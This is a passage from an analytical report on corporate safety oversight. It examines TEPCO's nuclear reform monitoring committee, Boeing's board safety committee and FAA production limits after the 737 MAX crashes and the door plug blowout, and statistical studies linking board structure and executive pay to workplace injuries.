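World Nuclear News' *Advisory committee reports on Tepco's self-assessment* describes the committee as independent and made up of five experts. TEPCO's *原子力改革の進め方について* (2012), a briefing in Japanese, shows that only four of the five initially came from outside the company: Dale Klein, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who led the committee; Barbara Judge, honorary chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority; Masafumi Sakurai, a former prosecutor who had served on the Japanese parliament's inquiry into the accident; and Kenichi Ohmae, a business executive. The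 fifth was TEPCO's chairman, Kazuhiko Shimokobe. By 2014, his successor, Fumio Sudo, held the seat, and a TEPCO fellow ran the committee's secretariat, according to TEPCO's *原子力改革の体制*.

The chairman's presence gave the committee a quick route to the board, but it also meant that one of the people the committee was supposed to watch took part in its discussions. The committee could only monitor, report and recommend. It could not order a repair or keep a reactor shut, and the board could abolish it.

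The committee also met less and less often. It was originally meant to meet every two months, according to Eco-Business' *TEPCO established in-house groups for nuclear reform*, which would have meant more than 40 meetings between October 2012 and February 2020. TEPCO's *Nuclear Safety Reform Plan FY2019Q4 Progress Report* (2020) lists the February 2020 meeting as the 17th, more than a year after the 16th.

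TEPCO had other reviewers who were closer to the work. A chart in *東京電力HD：原子力部門の監視・助言機能 体制図*, from Japan's industry ministry (METI), shows an internal Nuclear Safety Oversight Office. The office, set up in May 2013 under John Crofts, a former safety director of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, advised the president and the board. From 2017, a separate advisory board helped the head of the nuclear division with practical problems, including those at the plants.

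### A rebuke in 2015

The committee could criticize TEPCO severely. In early 2015 the public learned that TEPCO had failed to disclose radiation data from a drainage channel at Fukushima Daiichi. On March 6 Klein wrote to Sudo that people in Japan and abroad had concluded from the affair that TEPCO's character had not changed, and he called this extremely regrettable. The letter is attached to TEPCO's *情報公開に関する新たな方針について* (2015).

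The committee recommended that TEPCO promptly publish all radiation data bearing directly on the surrounding environment, even if the company could not yet explain the data. The committee also formed its own panel under Sakurai, with outside lawyers and technical specialists, to check the company's internal inquiry and investigate further where necessary. TEPCO was to open its files and make executives and staff available for interviews. The board adopted the new disclosure policy the same day.

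This was a good result for a body with no formal power. The committee had shown that it could get documents and question staff, so its later reliance on TEPCO's self-assessments was partly a choice. But in 2015 the committee was responding to a problem that was already public.

### How TEPCO graded itself

Three years after adopting the reform plan, TEPCO decided to assess its own progress from April 2013 to March 2016. A company team read documents, interviewed staff, watched them work and examined performance indicators at headquarters and at its three nuclear plants. Before the committee saw the results, the task force's secretary general reviewed them and TEPCO's president approved them. Both were responsible for the reform being assessed.

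The team used eight criteria, including governance, training, emergency response and workers' radiation exposure. None covered nuclear security, which means protecting a plant and its fuel from theft, sabotage and attack.

Within those limits the self-assessment was fairly candid. Some employees told the team that their work had not changed, or that managers told them to "carry out every step because they are all important". The team also found that TEPCO had a procedure for assessing the risks of a change before making it but did not use it widely enough, a weakness that later mattered at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Other evidence measured only activity, such as the chief nuclear officer's 71 visits to the plants in a year and the awards given to 67 employees for helping to build a stronger safety culture.

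TEPCO gave the committee a report on the self-assessment in September 2016 (TEPCO 2016). Randall Edington, a former chief nuclear officer at an American utility, helped the committee review the full version. On January 30, 2017, the committee concluded that TEPCO had "attained a certain level of achievement as a whole" (TEPCO 2017). Klein cited "significant progress along with areas where more progress is needed". The committee saw particular improvement in management's emphasis on safety, in emergency preparedness and in the work of the Nuclear Safety Oversight Office. It recommended that TEPCO keep instilling safety culture throughout the organisation, extend it to contractors and train managers better. Judge warned the company against complacency.

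Two weeks later TEPCO told the regulator about a problem with the building at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa from which staff were to manage an accident after an earthquake. A 2014 simulation had found that the strongest earthquake in the plant's design assumptions would badly damage the building, but TEPCO had left this out of its application to restart the plant, according to Japan Press Weekly, a partisan publication. The omission dated from the period that the self-assessment covered, and it was a failure of disclosure, the subject on which the committee had pressed TEPCO hardest.

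The committee was even more positive in February 2020. According to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, the committee rated TEPCO's efforts highly and found that the company was assessing itself more strictly and had made major progress on governance. Klein had visited Kashiwazaki-Kariwa two months earlier and said its new safety equipment provided "a major safety margin". He told reporters that the committee wanted to know whether TEPCO could recognise problems without others pointing them out.

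### The identity card and the intrusion detectors

On September 20, 2020, an operator at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant could not find his identity card and did not want to be late. He took a colleague's card from an unlocked locker and gave the colleague's name at several gates. Two guards noticed that he did not look like the photograph, but neither stopped him. One of them, a TEPCO employee, registered the operator's biometric data on the colleague's card, and he went on to the main control room. The plant discovered the misuse the next day, when the card's owner set off an authentication error, and reported it to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority.

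The other failure came to light in January 2021, after a contractor accidentally damaged one of the plant's intrusion detectors and the regulator told TEPCO to check the rest of its security equipment. TEPCO had been slow to repair failed detectors, and the extra surveillance it used in the meantime was inadequate. In March the regulator rated the failure "red", its most serious grade. It had rated the identity card case "white", a milder grade.

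TEPCO spent six months investigating both cases. On the regulator's instructions, it also appointed an outside committee, led by former senior prosecutor Toshihiko Itami, to test its conclusions. According to TEPCO's *Summary of the Improvement Action Report on Unauthorized ID Card Use* (2021), Itami's committee had access to all security information. It held 31 interviews with 29 people, including the president, surveyed about 4,000 people in the nuclear business and inspected the site.

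### Why nobody repaired the detectors

The trouble with the detectors began when TEPCO tried to save money. It leased them from a specialist security company, which also maintained them. After the Fukushima accident, the plant kept renewing the leases without replacing the equipment. By fiscal 2020 the equipment was about 15 years old, compared with seven and ten years at TEPCO's two Fukushima plants. In 2016 the plant began buying its own equipment, and its annual lease payments fell from about 1.34 billion yen to 130 million over five years.

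The contractor warned the plant, and then the head of TEPCO's nuclear division, that losing this income would affect the quality of maintenance. Head office only advised it to talk to the plant. In 2019 the plant cut the maintenance contract as well. The contractor reduced its local team from six people to three, and its first-response engineers had to travel from Tokyo. Plant staff began waiting until several detectors had failed before ordering repairs. There was no sign that anyone had assessed the risks of these changes.

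The security staff believed they could take their time over repairs as long as they watched the gaps in some other way, usually by camera. From about early 2019, some guards doubted that anyone could properly watch so many substitute camera views at once, but managers rarely visited the guards' control room. Some gate guards who worked for contractors said they found it hard to challenge anyone because TEPCO employees had complained about them in the past.

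Several people outside the security group had seen part of the problem:

| Who | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Staff from other TEPCO sites | Fiscal 2015 | Pointed out the slow repairs, but accepted the plant's explanation |
| Internal auditors | Fiscal 2017 | Noted the slow repairs, but did not recommend faster ones |
| Internal auditors | Fiscal 2018 | Did not follow up on the length of repairs |
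| The regulator | Every month | Received a written report on every defect and did not object |

Security staff took the regulator's silence as approval. The president received a security report about once a year, and it did not mention the equipment. TEPCO concluded that neither he nor the head of the nuclear division could have learned of the problem from their regular reports. But it accepted that the division head, who had heard the contractor's warning directly, could have prevented the failure.

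### What it took to lift the ban

The regulator decided that the detector failure could have led to a serious security situation. It would prohibit the plant from moving nuclear fuel until it was evident that TEPCO's improvements were effective, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *FY 2020 Annual Report*. The order, issued on April 14, 2021, prevented TEPCO from loading fuel into a reactor and therefore from restarting the plant.

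Some of the fixes were simple. By September 2021 the plant was restoring every failed detector within a day. It had installed another biometric reader at an entrance and no longer let guards change anyone's registration at the gate. TEPCO also planned to replace old equipment on a schedule, add security staff and change what plant managers had to report to senior executives.

The regulator required more than a convincing plan before it would lift the ban. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *FY 2021 Annual Report* describes three phases of extra inspections. Inspectors first established the facts, then checked whether the corrections were working in practice, and finally returned to any problems they had found. They were still in the second phase in April 2022. The regulator lifted the ban in December 2023, more than two and a half years after imposing it.

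Three months later, specialists from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examined the plant's security. They praised managers' efforts to build a stronger security culture but recommended further work on preventing insider threats, enforcing internal rules and carrying out maintenance plans, according to TEPCO's *International Observers and Nuclear Safety at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa*. The plant had been weak in all three areas in 2020.

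### The restart and the end of the committee

In May 2024 a team that included a representative of the monitoring committee spent five days at the plant, inspecting equipment and interviewing staff and managers. About 40 percent of the operators had never run a working reactor, because the plant had been idle for so long, but the team thought their training was rigorous. It found no problems with safety culture and judged that TEPCO was making "sound and adequate preparations" to restart Unit 7. Klein watched an emergency exercise that December and said he was convinced the plant was ready.

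TEPCO restarted Unit 6 first. The governor of Niigata, where the plant stands, gave his approval in November 2025, and the reactor started on the evening of January 21, 2026. TEPCO suspended operation the next morning, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident*, but the plant was running again by June. By then Unit 6's spent fuel pool was 88 percent full. The plant is one of three in Japan whose pools will fill within five years, and its general manager told Yamaguchi that power generation would eventually stall without a solid plan for the fuel.

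In November 2026 TEPCO postponed the restart of Unit 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa because of a construction problem, according to *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (Paraskova, 2026). *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (Haberler, 2026) reports that the delay will be more than a year because TEPCO is behind schedule in building a facility to protect the reactor against terrorism.

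TEPCO disbanded the committee on September 30, 2026, after a board vote on August 27, seven months after the restart. In its English notice, *Disbandment of the Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee* (2026), the company said the committee had "fulfilled its objectives and role". The Japanese version, *原子力改革監視委員会の廃止について* (2026), is more cautious, using a phrase that means "largely achieved". Neither version mentions a successor. The committee lasted 14 years, far longer than the monitors at BP and PG&E, but TEPCO, the company it monitored, decided when to end it.

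### Did the committee miss the decay?

One reading is that the committee missed the decline at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa because it relied on TEPCO's view of itself. The other is that the committee could not in practice oversee security, and that the plant did improve in safety, which was the committee's actual field.

There is solid evidence for the improvement. By May 2020 TEPCO had finished the plant's seawall, a reservoir for emergency cooling water and equipment to prevent hydrogen explosions. It was still working on filtered vents and much of the fire protection for Units 6 and 7. But the committee deserves little credit for the construction, because TEPCO marked only seven of the measures as its own initiative, and the regulator's new rules probably explain most of the others. In April 2021 TEPCO had to explain to local officials why some of its safety works were unfinished (*柏崎刈羽原子力発電所における「核物質防護事案」と「安全対策工事の一部未完了」に関する経緯と今後の対応方針について*,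 2021).

The argument about security also has some force, because the reform plan was about nuclear safety and security arrangements are confidential. TEPCO had to make special arrangements to give Itami's committee the information it needed. But TEPCO has since weakened this argument by stating on its website that the monitoring committee had assessed the plant's "security and safety" for 13 years.

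The causes of the failures weaken it further. Managers did not visit the work site, contractors were reluctant to speak up, and the plant changed its maintenance without assessing the risk. These are faults of culture and governance, which the committee had been giving its opinion on since 2012. TEPCO's own staff had listed two of them as general weaknesses in a self-evaluation the year before the 2021 inquiry, but nobody asked where in the company they were doing harm.

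The committee's 2017 verdict is easier to defend than its 2020 one, because the self-assessment behind it ended in March 2016 and TEPCO's figures show repairs starting to fall behind in the fiscal year that began that April. By February 2020, the maintenance team had shrunk by half and repairs that took over 30 days were becoming more common. The committee still praised TEPCO's governance, a few weeks after its chairman had toured the plant.

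The first reading is therefore closer to the truth, though reviewing the same self-assessments more strictly would probably not have helped. The committee received them through TEPCO's president, whose own reports did not mention the broken detectors. American peer inspectors, by contrast, watch the work themselves. Someone from the committee would have had to sit with the guards at their screens and ask what worried them, a question some of the guards could have answered by 2019.

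## Boeing's board safety committee after the 737 MAX crashes

TEPCO relied on outside advisers to oversee its reforms, while Boeing relied mainly on its own directors, who created a permanent safety committee after two 737 MAX airliners crashed. The crashes, of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading led the flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

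The new committee had a broad mandate and met often. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 because workers had left out the four bolts meant to hold it in place.

### What the board lacked before the crashes

In September 2021 Zurn let the shareholders' claims over the crashes go ahead, and the ruling describes how Boeing's board worked without a safety committee. The audit committee oversaw risk but concentrated on financial risk. The directors set aside no regular time for safety and did not require managers to report safety problems to them, so they heard mostly what managers chose to raise. The company's channels for employee complaints did not lead to the board. The directors held their first call about the Lion Air crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional.

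Zurn had to accept the shareholders' allegations as true at that stage, so they are not trial findings, but the shareholders had based many of them on Boeing's own board papers. The court concluded that a majority of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability, according to JD Supra, and the board then agreed to settle for $237.5 million.

### The reforms of 2019 to 2022

In April 2019 Boeing's board set up a temporary committee to review how the company designed its airplanes. That September the board created a permanent one, the Aerospace Safety Committee. Although the crashes came from a design fault, the board also made the new committee responsible for overseeing manufacturing, maintenance and delivery. It thus avoided the narrow mandates that had limited the monitors at BP and PG&E.

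The safety committee's first chair was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Boeing Names New Safety Panel* (2019). He was used to dangerous technology, but he had been a Boeing director since 2009, including throughout the development of the 737 MAX. The board also added safety-related experience to the factors it would consider in choosing new directors.

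Several other changes affected how information reached the top. They are listed in *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, a study that Congress required of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers. All of Boeing's engineers now reported up to the chief engineer. The leader of a new product safety organisation reported to both the chief engineer and the Aerospace Safety Committee, the kind of link that Massey's court order had required and Massey had ignored. Employees got an online portal called Speak Up for confidential reports. The board separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive, and in 2021 Boeing appointed a chief aerospace safety officer under the chief engineer.

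In the shareholder settlement, Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with experience in aerospace, engineering or product safety, and to provide an ombudsperson for employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. The ombudsperson programme began in 2022.

Executive pay changed less. The committee advised on safety metrics for bonuses, but product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of the annual award for 2022. That was less than half the weight BP had given to injury rates before Texas City. Boeing's long-term awards also required executives to complete a safety training course.

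### A safety system promised in 2015

The idea for the most ambitious reform, a safety management system, predated the crashes. Such a system is a company-wide procedure for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking that the remedies work. In 2009 the FAA asked manufacturers whether it should make these systems compulsory. Boeing replied that it liked the principles but that the benefits for its own safety and compliance were "expected to be small".

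In December 2015 Boeing promised to implement a safety management system as part of a settlement covering 13 FAA enforcement investigations. It was still developing the system when the two 737 MAX crashes occurred. The attention of Boeing's board probably sped up the work, and the FAA accepted the system in December 2020. The system began operating in June 2021 but did not yet cover everyone who built airplanes. Boeing aimed to integrate it fully on the production line in 2025, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

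### What the expert panel found

The FAA's expert panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. Its members included two NASA specialists and several FAA employees, one of whom managed the office that oversees Boeing. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions. It also held over 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with people at Boeing and the FAA ranging from line workers to senior executives.

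The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Its best-known conclusion is that there was a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Many employees could not explain what the safety management system was for. The manuals met international standards but were long, complicated and constantly changing. Boeing's only explanation for revising the main manual between 2022 and 2023 was "Major Rewrite".

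Employees also distrusted the new reporting channels. Many doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to report concerns to their own manager, but managers did not always enter these reports in the safety system. A manager who decided an employee's pay and promotion could also investigate that employee's complaint. People in every kind of job doubted that the safety programme would last.

Boeing knew how many employees had completed its safety training but did not measure how well they understood it. The panel also asked for figures on whether the company's reforms had worked in the unit of over 1,000 people who carry out inspections and approve designs for the FAA. Boeing supplied none, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively checking whether the reforms had worked in that unit. Elsewhere, Boeing had a dashboard of safety indicators, though few employees knew about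 it.

Some reforms had helped. Reorganising the certification unit had made it harder for managers to interfere with its members or retaliate against them, although managers could still do so through pay and furlough rankings. Safety training had become more practical each year, and the panel praised a programme in which employees taught their colleagues safety management.

The panel could not publish Boeing's confidential documents and rarely reported how many employees held a given view, so outsiders cannot check its judgments in detail. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some employees before their interviews. This would more likely have made them guarded than critical, so their criticism is somewhat more credible. The findings reveal much less about the Aerospace Safety Committee itself. The panel interviewed one director and based its discussion of the board mainly on a notice to shareholders.

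### The missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 took off from Portland, Oregon, with 177 people on board. Six minutes later a door plug blew out, leaving a hole about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The pilots landed safely.

The airplane was three months old. In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had removed four bolts to open the plug so that contractors could repair rivets next to it. Boeing's rules required a written record of the removal, which would have triggered an inspection after the plug was closed, but nobody made the record. The next day, when none of the specialised workers were on duty, somebody closed the plug without the bolts. The plug crept upward during later flights until it came loose.

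Boeing had known for years that its instruction on removing parts did not work well. Problems with it went back at least ten years, and Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. By then it ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases where the rule applied. From 2018 to 2023 it was involved in 16 regulatory compliance cases across Boeing's factories, nine of which the company reported itself. Boeing sent 12 alerts about removing parts in four years, mostly by email.

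The new safety system did pick up the problem. In June 2023, three months before workers opened the plug, Boeing began a formal risk assessment of part removals, but had not finished it when the accident happened. The NTSB called the system "immature" and found that it had not identified the danger in advance. Investigators interviewed 15 manufacturing, quality and contract staff connected with the 737 line, and none could explain what a safety management system was. Most thought "safety culture" meant preventing injuries at work. The same confusion of personal safety with process safety had misled BP.

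The NTSB identified Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause of the door plug blowout, and poor FAA oversight as a contributing factor. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) quotes its chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA".

### Whether the committee could have caught it

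Zurn's 2026 ruling on the door plug suit showed that the Aerospace Safety Committee was active. Senior executives knew about the trouble with part removals, but it is unclear how much they told the directors. It would be unreasonable to expect a board committee to read a 50-page factory instruction.

Boeing lost many experienced workers during the pandemic, when 737 production fell below ten airplanes a month. In 2022 it began hiring quickly to bring output back towards the 52 a month it had reached before 2018, and many of the recruits had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly half to 25 or 30 percent over a decade. Boeing's senior vice president of quality told investigators that she knew of no risk assessment of this decline in experience.

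Directors do discuss plans to raise production, and the committee could have asked for such an assessment before supporting this one. By early 2023, staff were saying that the newcomers needed more training. If the committee asked for more training or slower growth, it did not get enough of either before the accident.

Committee members still heard a good deal of bad news, so the committee doesn't fit the usual account of reforms becoming a formality. But more than four years after the committee began work, the safety system meant to turn the board's concern into changes on the factory floor was still not fully in place there.

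### What the FAA's production limit changed

The FAA acted much faster. The day after the accident, it grounded 737-9s with door plugs until airlines had inspected them, and almost all of the 171 affected airplanes had passed by the end of January. It also stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production. The limit was 38 airplanes a month, according to Particle News. Catchpole and Shepardson (2026) called the limit unprecedented in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*.

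The limit let the factory keep running, whereas the NRC's order had shut down Peach Bottom. Boeing had been making about 30 to 38 of the airplanes a month before the accident, so the limit mainly prevented growth. But Boeing had plenty of orders and had been hiring to grow, and it now had to satisfy the FAA about the factory's condition before it could sell more airplanes.

FAA inspectors audited the production line and found faults in how Boeing controlled manufacturing and stored parts. The agency started hiring more than 15 additional inspectors, and its senior leaders met Boeing every week. It also ordered the company to write a comprehensive plan for quality and safety. For the plan, Boeing selected six indicators, which it then refined with the FAA:

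- the share of employees who are proficient in their work
- hours spent correcting defects that reach final assembly from suppliers and Boeing's own parts plants
- shortages of parts
- total hours of rework per airplane in final assembly
- jobs still unfinished when an airplane leaves the factory
- defects found per airplane at the final "ticketing" stage

Boeing was already collecting these figures but had used them more to track production than to look for safety risks. Now a bad enough result is supposed to trigger a risk assessment. Workers must also finish certain tasks before a 737 moves to the next position on the line, unless Boeing has assessed the risk and planned how to manage it. New members of the door team must perform each of their tasks ten times under supervision. Only employees with extra training can start the paperwork for removing a part.

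Unlike most of the earlier reforms, these changes reached the people building airplanes. The timing suggests that the FAA's pressure was important, but the limit was not the only cause. The blowout was a public scandal that would have pushed Boeing to act anyway, and some of the work, including the assessment of part removals, had started before the limit. The directors may also have pressed for changes in private.

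The FAA had not been much use before the accident either. It had five inspectors assigned to the 737 programme in the autumn of 2023. In the previous year its auditors had recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton without mentioning the instruction on part removals, although FAA staff knew of the instruction's history. The agency normally destroyed enforcement records five years after closing a case, which made old problems harder to spot. It had accepted Boeing's safety management system without inspecting how the company used it, and most of the inspectors interviewed had no training in such systems. The Transportation Department's inspector general found similar weaknesses in October 2024, and the FAA set itself deadlines as late as March 2028 for fixing them.

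### From a monitor to a consultant

Federal prosecutors could also have required an outside monitor at Boeing. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the 737 MAX's flight control software, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. The Justice Department postponed prosecution for three years on condition that Boeing improve its compliance programme. During that period, which ended two days after the door plug blew out, the department let the company report on its own progress.

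In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate programme against fraud. Boeing disagreed, but in July it accepted a deal to plead guilty. The deal would have put Boeing on probation for three years under an independent monitor and required it to invest at least $455 million in compliance and safety. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. He objected to a diversity provision in the process for choosing the monitor and to the court's small role in the monitor's work.

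The department agreed in May 2025 not to prosecute, though it could have negotiated a plea with a stronger monitor. It was cutting back on monitors generally at the time. Boeing kept its spending commitment and promised more money to victims' families, but in place of the monitor it would hire a compliance consultant to recommend improvements and report to the government. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he thought the agreement did not provide the accountability needed to protect passengers.

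The consultant is in a weaker position than PG&E's court-appointed monitor, who could complain to a judge. Still, the loss to airplane safety may be modest, because the criminal case was about deceiving a regulator, and a monitor whose mandate focused on fraud might never have looked at how workers record the removal of a bolt.

### Boeing's position in 2026

Boeing cites its new indicators as evidence of improvement and says they have helped it direct risk assessments to the right places. Accident investigators agreed in June 2025 that Boeing and the FAA had improved their training and processes, but thought both still needed to get better at identifying manufacturing risks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025).

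The FAA's decisions are better evidence than Boeing's account, because the agency can refuse production increases. It let Boeing raise production to 42 a month in October 2025 and to 47 in May 2026. Stephanie Pope, who runs the commercial airplane business, told reporters in July that Boeing was using its safety management system to decide when it was ready for each increase. That is a change from 2022, when Boeing expanded its workforce and its quality chief knew of no risk assessment. But it does not show how Boeing would behave if it no longer needed the FAA's permission.

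Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that Boeing has taken longer than it expected to settle at 47 airplanes a month because it cannot make wings fast enough. Boeing hopes to reach 52 in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. That would be about its rate before the crashes. Some of the growth depends on a new assembly line, the North Line. Boeing must complete an FAA audit before it can deliver airplanes from that line, according to *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026).

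A rule the FAA issued in April 2024 will also make the safety management system mandatory. Boeing must have one that meets federal requirements by 2027, 12 years after it first promised to implement one.

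## Statistical studies of board committees, injuries and risk

Boeing, BP and Massey attracted close study because they had disasters. Statistical research can avoid that bias by comparing hundreds of companies, most of which never had a disaster. The studies that come closest to measuring the effect of a board committee are in banking, where a law made some companies create risk committees that others had already created by choice. Research on physical safety mostly examines other features of boards, such as how many directors are independent of management, and it counts everyday injuries instead of disasters.

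### How little the reviews found

Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues (2021), in *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety*, searched eight databases for research linking company boards to workers' health and safety. They wanted to compare the boards of companies with healthy and less healthy workforces and trace how each board had affected workers' health. Their search, which ran to May 2017, found no such comparison, so they changed their question and listed the gaps in the research.

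The reviewers included 49 publications, of which 28 contained data, 16 only offered advice, and five made recommendations that went far beyond their data. The data mostly described what directors did or believed. None of it showed how, or how much, any board activity changed the number of injuries. The reviewers could not search every business database, and several relevant studies have appeared since 2017.

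One of the 49, Murphy's 2016 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, dealt specifically with board safety committees. Murphy found no conclusive evidence that the committees improved safety, although 90 percent of their members were convinced that the committees strongly improved it. Murphy also found no evidence that the members had formal safety qualifications. Members can see the questions they ask and the promises managers make in reply, but they can't see what would have happened without the committee, so their confidence is weak evidence. The inconclusive result doesn't show that the committees were useless, either. By Murphy's figures, 25 to 40 percent of listed companies in a selection of high-income countries had one, so many companies have adopted these committees even though their effect on safety is unknown.

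Britain's nuclear regulator asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace safety regulator, whether good corporate governance leads to good safety. HSE's *Exploring the Relationships Between Corporate Governance and Safety* (2023) also found little research on the question, so it examined ten well-documented failures instead, including the 737 MAX crashes and a 2011 refinery explosion in Wales that killed four people. Directors and senior leaders in these cases had often dismissed bad news or punished the people who brought it. HSE concluded that poor governance probably contributes to many major accidents, but that the benefits of good governance remain unproven.

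HSE had looked only at failures, and it thought it would be a mistake to assume that other organisations are free of these faults.

### Why researchers count injuries instead of disasters

The obvious study would compare the number of disasters at companies with and without a safety committee. Disasters are too rare for this to work. Suppose that a major accident strikes once in every 500 firm-years (a firm-year is one company observed for one year), and that a committee halves the risk to one in 1,000. The number of firm-years needed in each group is approximately

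n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the yearly risk without a committee (0.002) and p₂ is the risk with one (0.001). The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent if committees do nothing. The 0.84 gives the study 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The answer is about 23,500 firm-years in each group.

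In a study of that size, the expected number of accidents would be about 47 at the companies without committees and 23 or 24 at the companies with them. A researcher following 500 hazardous companies, half of them with committees, would need 94 years to collect the data. If a committee cut the risk by only a quarter, the study would need about 110,000 firm-years in each group. Even these figures are too low in practice, because the same equipment and managers stay at a company from one year to the next, so 20 years of data from one company provide less information than one year from each of 20 companies.

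Injuries are common enough to study statistically with a sample of a few hundred companies. But injury rates mostly reflect personal safety, which improved at BP while its pipes were corroding. Employers also report their own injuries, so when a board presses managers for lower numbers, part of any drop may come from underreporting.

### Companies that had to appoint independent directors

Companies choose their own directors, which makes simple comparisons unreliable. A well-run company might have both an independent board and safe factories without one causing the other. Guo and Wang, in *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health*, addressed this problem by using a change in stock exchange rules. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and fully independent audit, pay and nominating committees.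 Some companies had to change their boards, while others already complied.

Guo and Wang studied the injury records of 377 companies from 1996 to 2008. Eighty-eight of the companies had to change their boards, according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*. Those 88 had nearly 1,600 establishments, or workplaces, and the others had more than 4,100. The records covered almost 35,000 establishment-years.

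Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. Suppose yearly injuries fall from 12 to 8 per 100 workers at the companies that had to change their boards, and from 8 to 6 at the companies that did not. The estimated effect of the new rule is the first fall minus the second, or 2 fewer injuries per 100 workers. Anything that lowered injuries by the same amount in both groups, such as safer machinery, cancels out.

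Injury rates at the companies that had to change fell by 9 to 10 percent of the sample average, compared with the other companies. The chance that one of their workplaces would violate OSHA's safety standards fell by 17 percent of the average. These companies also spent more on safety relative to their assets and sales, and became more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to safety targets.

The gains came mainly at companies with a large share of long-term investors who had a record of caring about employees. They were also larger where the company faced more press coverage or a higher risk of lawsuits over its treatment of workers, and smaller where a strong union was already pushing for safety. Guo and Wang argue that independent directors correct managers who spend too little on safety because the directors' careers depend on shareholders' approval. If that is right, independent directors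 protect workers mainly when shareholders want them to.

Difference-in-differences works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Before the reform, the companies that later had to change had nearly 4.4 more injuries a year per 100 full-time workers than the other companies. If injuries had then fallen by 25 percent everywhere for reasons unrelated to boards, the gap would have shrunk by about 1.1, and that drop would have appeared as an effect of the rule in a simple version of the method. The strength of the result therefore depends on how well the analysis adjusted for the different starting points.

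The figure of 35,000 also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the rule changed only 88 boards and all of a company's workplaces share the same directors.

### The opposite result from the same reform

*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a paper presented at an accounting conference in January 2022, reports that injuries rose at companies that moved to independent boards. It uses the same wave of reform, which began with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a federal law on corporate governance and accounting. The abstract does not give the size of the increase.

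The two studies' findings on pay also differ. In the conference paper, companies whose boards became mostly independent were less likely to tie executives' pay to safety. Safety-linked pay and safer workplaces go together in both studies, so the differences between the studies are probably not just due to chance error in the injury figures. They may come from which companies the researchers included, or how they decided which ones the reform had affected.

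Weighting could also matter. A company with 100 workplaces has far more influence in a study that counts workplaces than in one that counts each company once. If companies with many workplaces responded differently from the rest, the two methods could produce estimates with opposite signs.

Either result could be true of some companies. Independent directors might stop managers from cutting safety budgets to save money this year, or they might press for higher short-term earnings and encourage those cuts. Research reported by ISHN gives some support to the second possibility. Companies under pressure to meet earnings forecasts had 10 to 15 percent more injuries, and the link was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation. Guo and Wang's finding about shareholders also supports this possibility, because a sample with fewer patient investors could easily have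 shown a smaller benefit or none.

Guo and Wang's estimate deserves more weight because they reported its size and checked whether the effect was larger where their explanation predicts it should be. But there is a contrary result from the same reform, so the evidence doesn't establish that adding independent directors will reduce injuries at a particular company.

The evidence on executive pay is more consistent. The conference paper found fewer injuries where pay depended partly on safety, and more where executives stood to gain from a more volatile share price. Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz (2024) found a similar pattern in official records of workplace violations, using an accounting change that led companies to grant fewer stock options. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in chief executives' incentive to take risks went with 6.7 percent more violations and 5.5 percent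 higher penalties. A board committee that sets executive pay may therefore affect safety even if it doesn't discuss safety.

### When executives became personally liable

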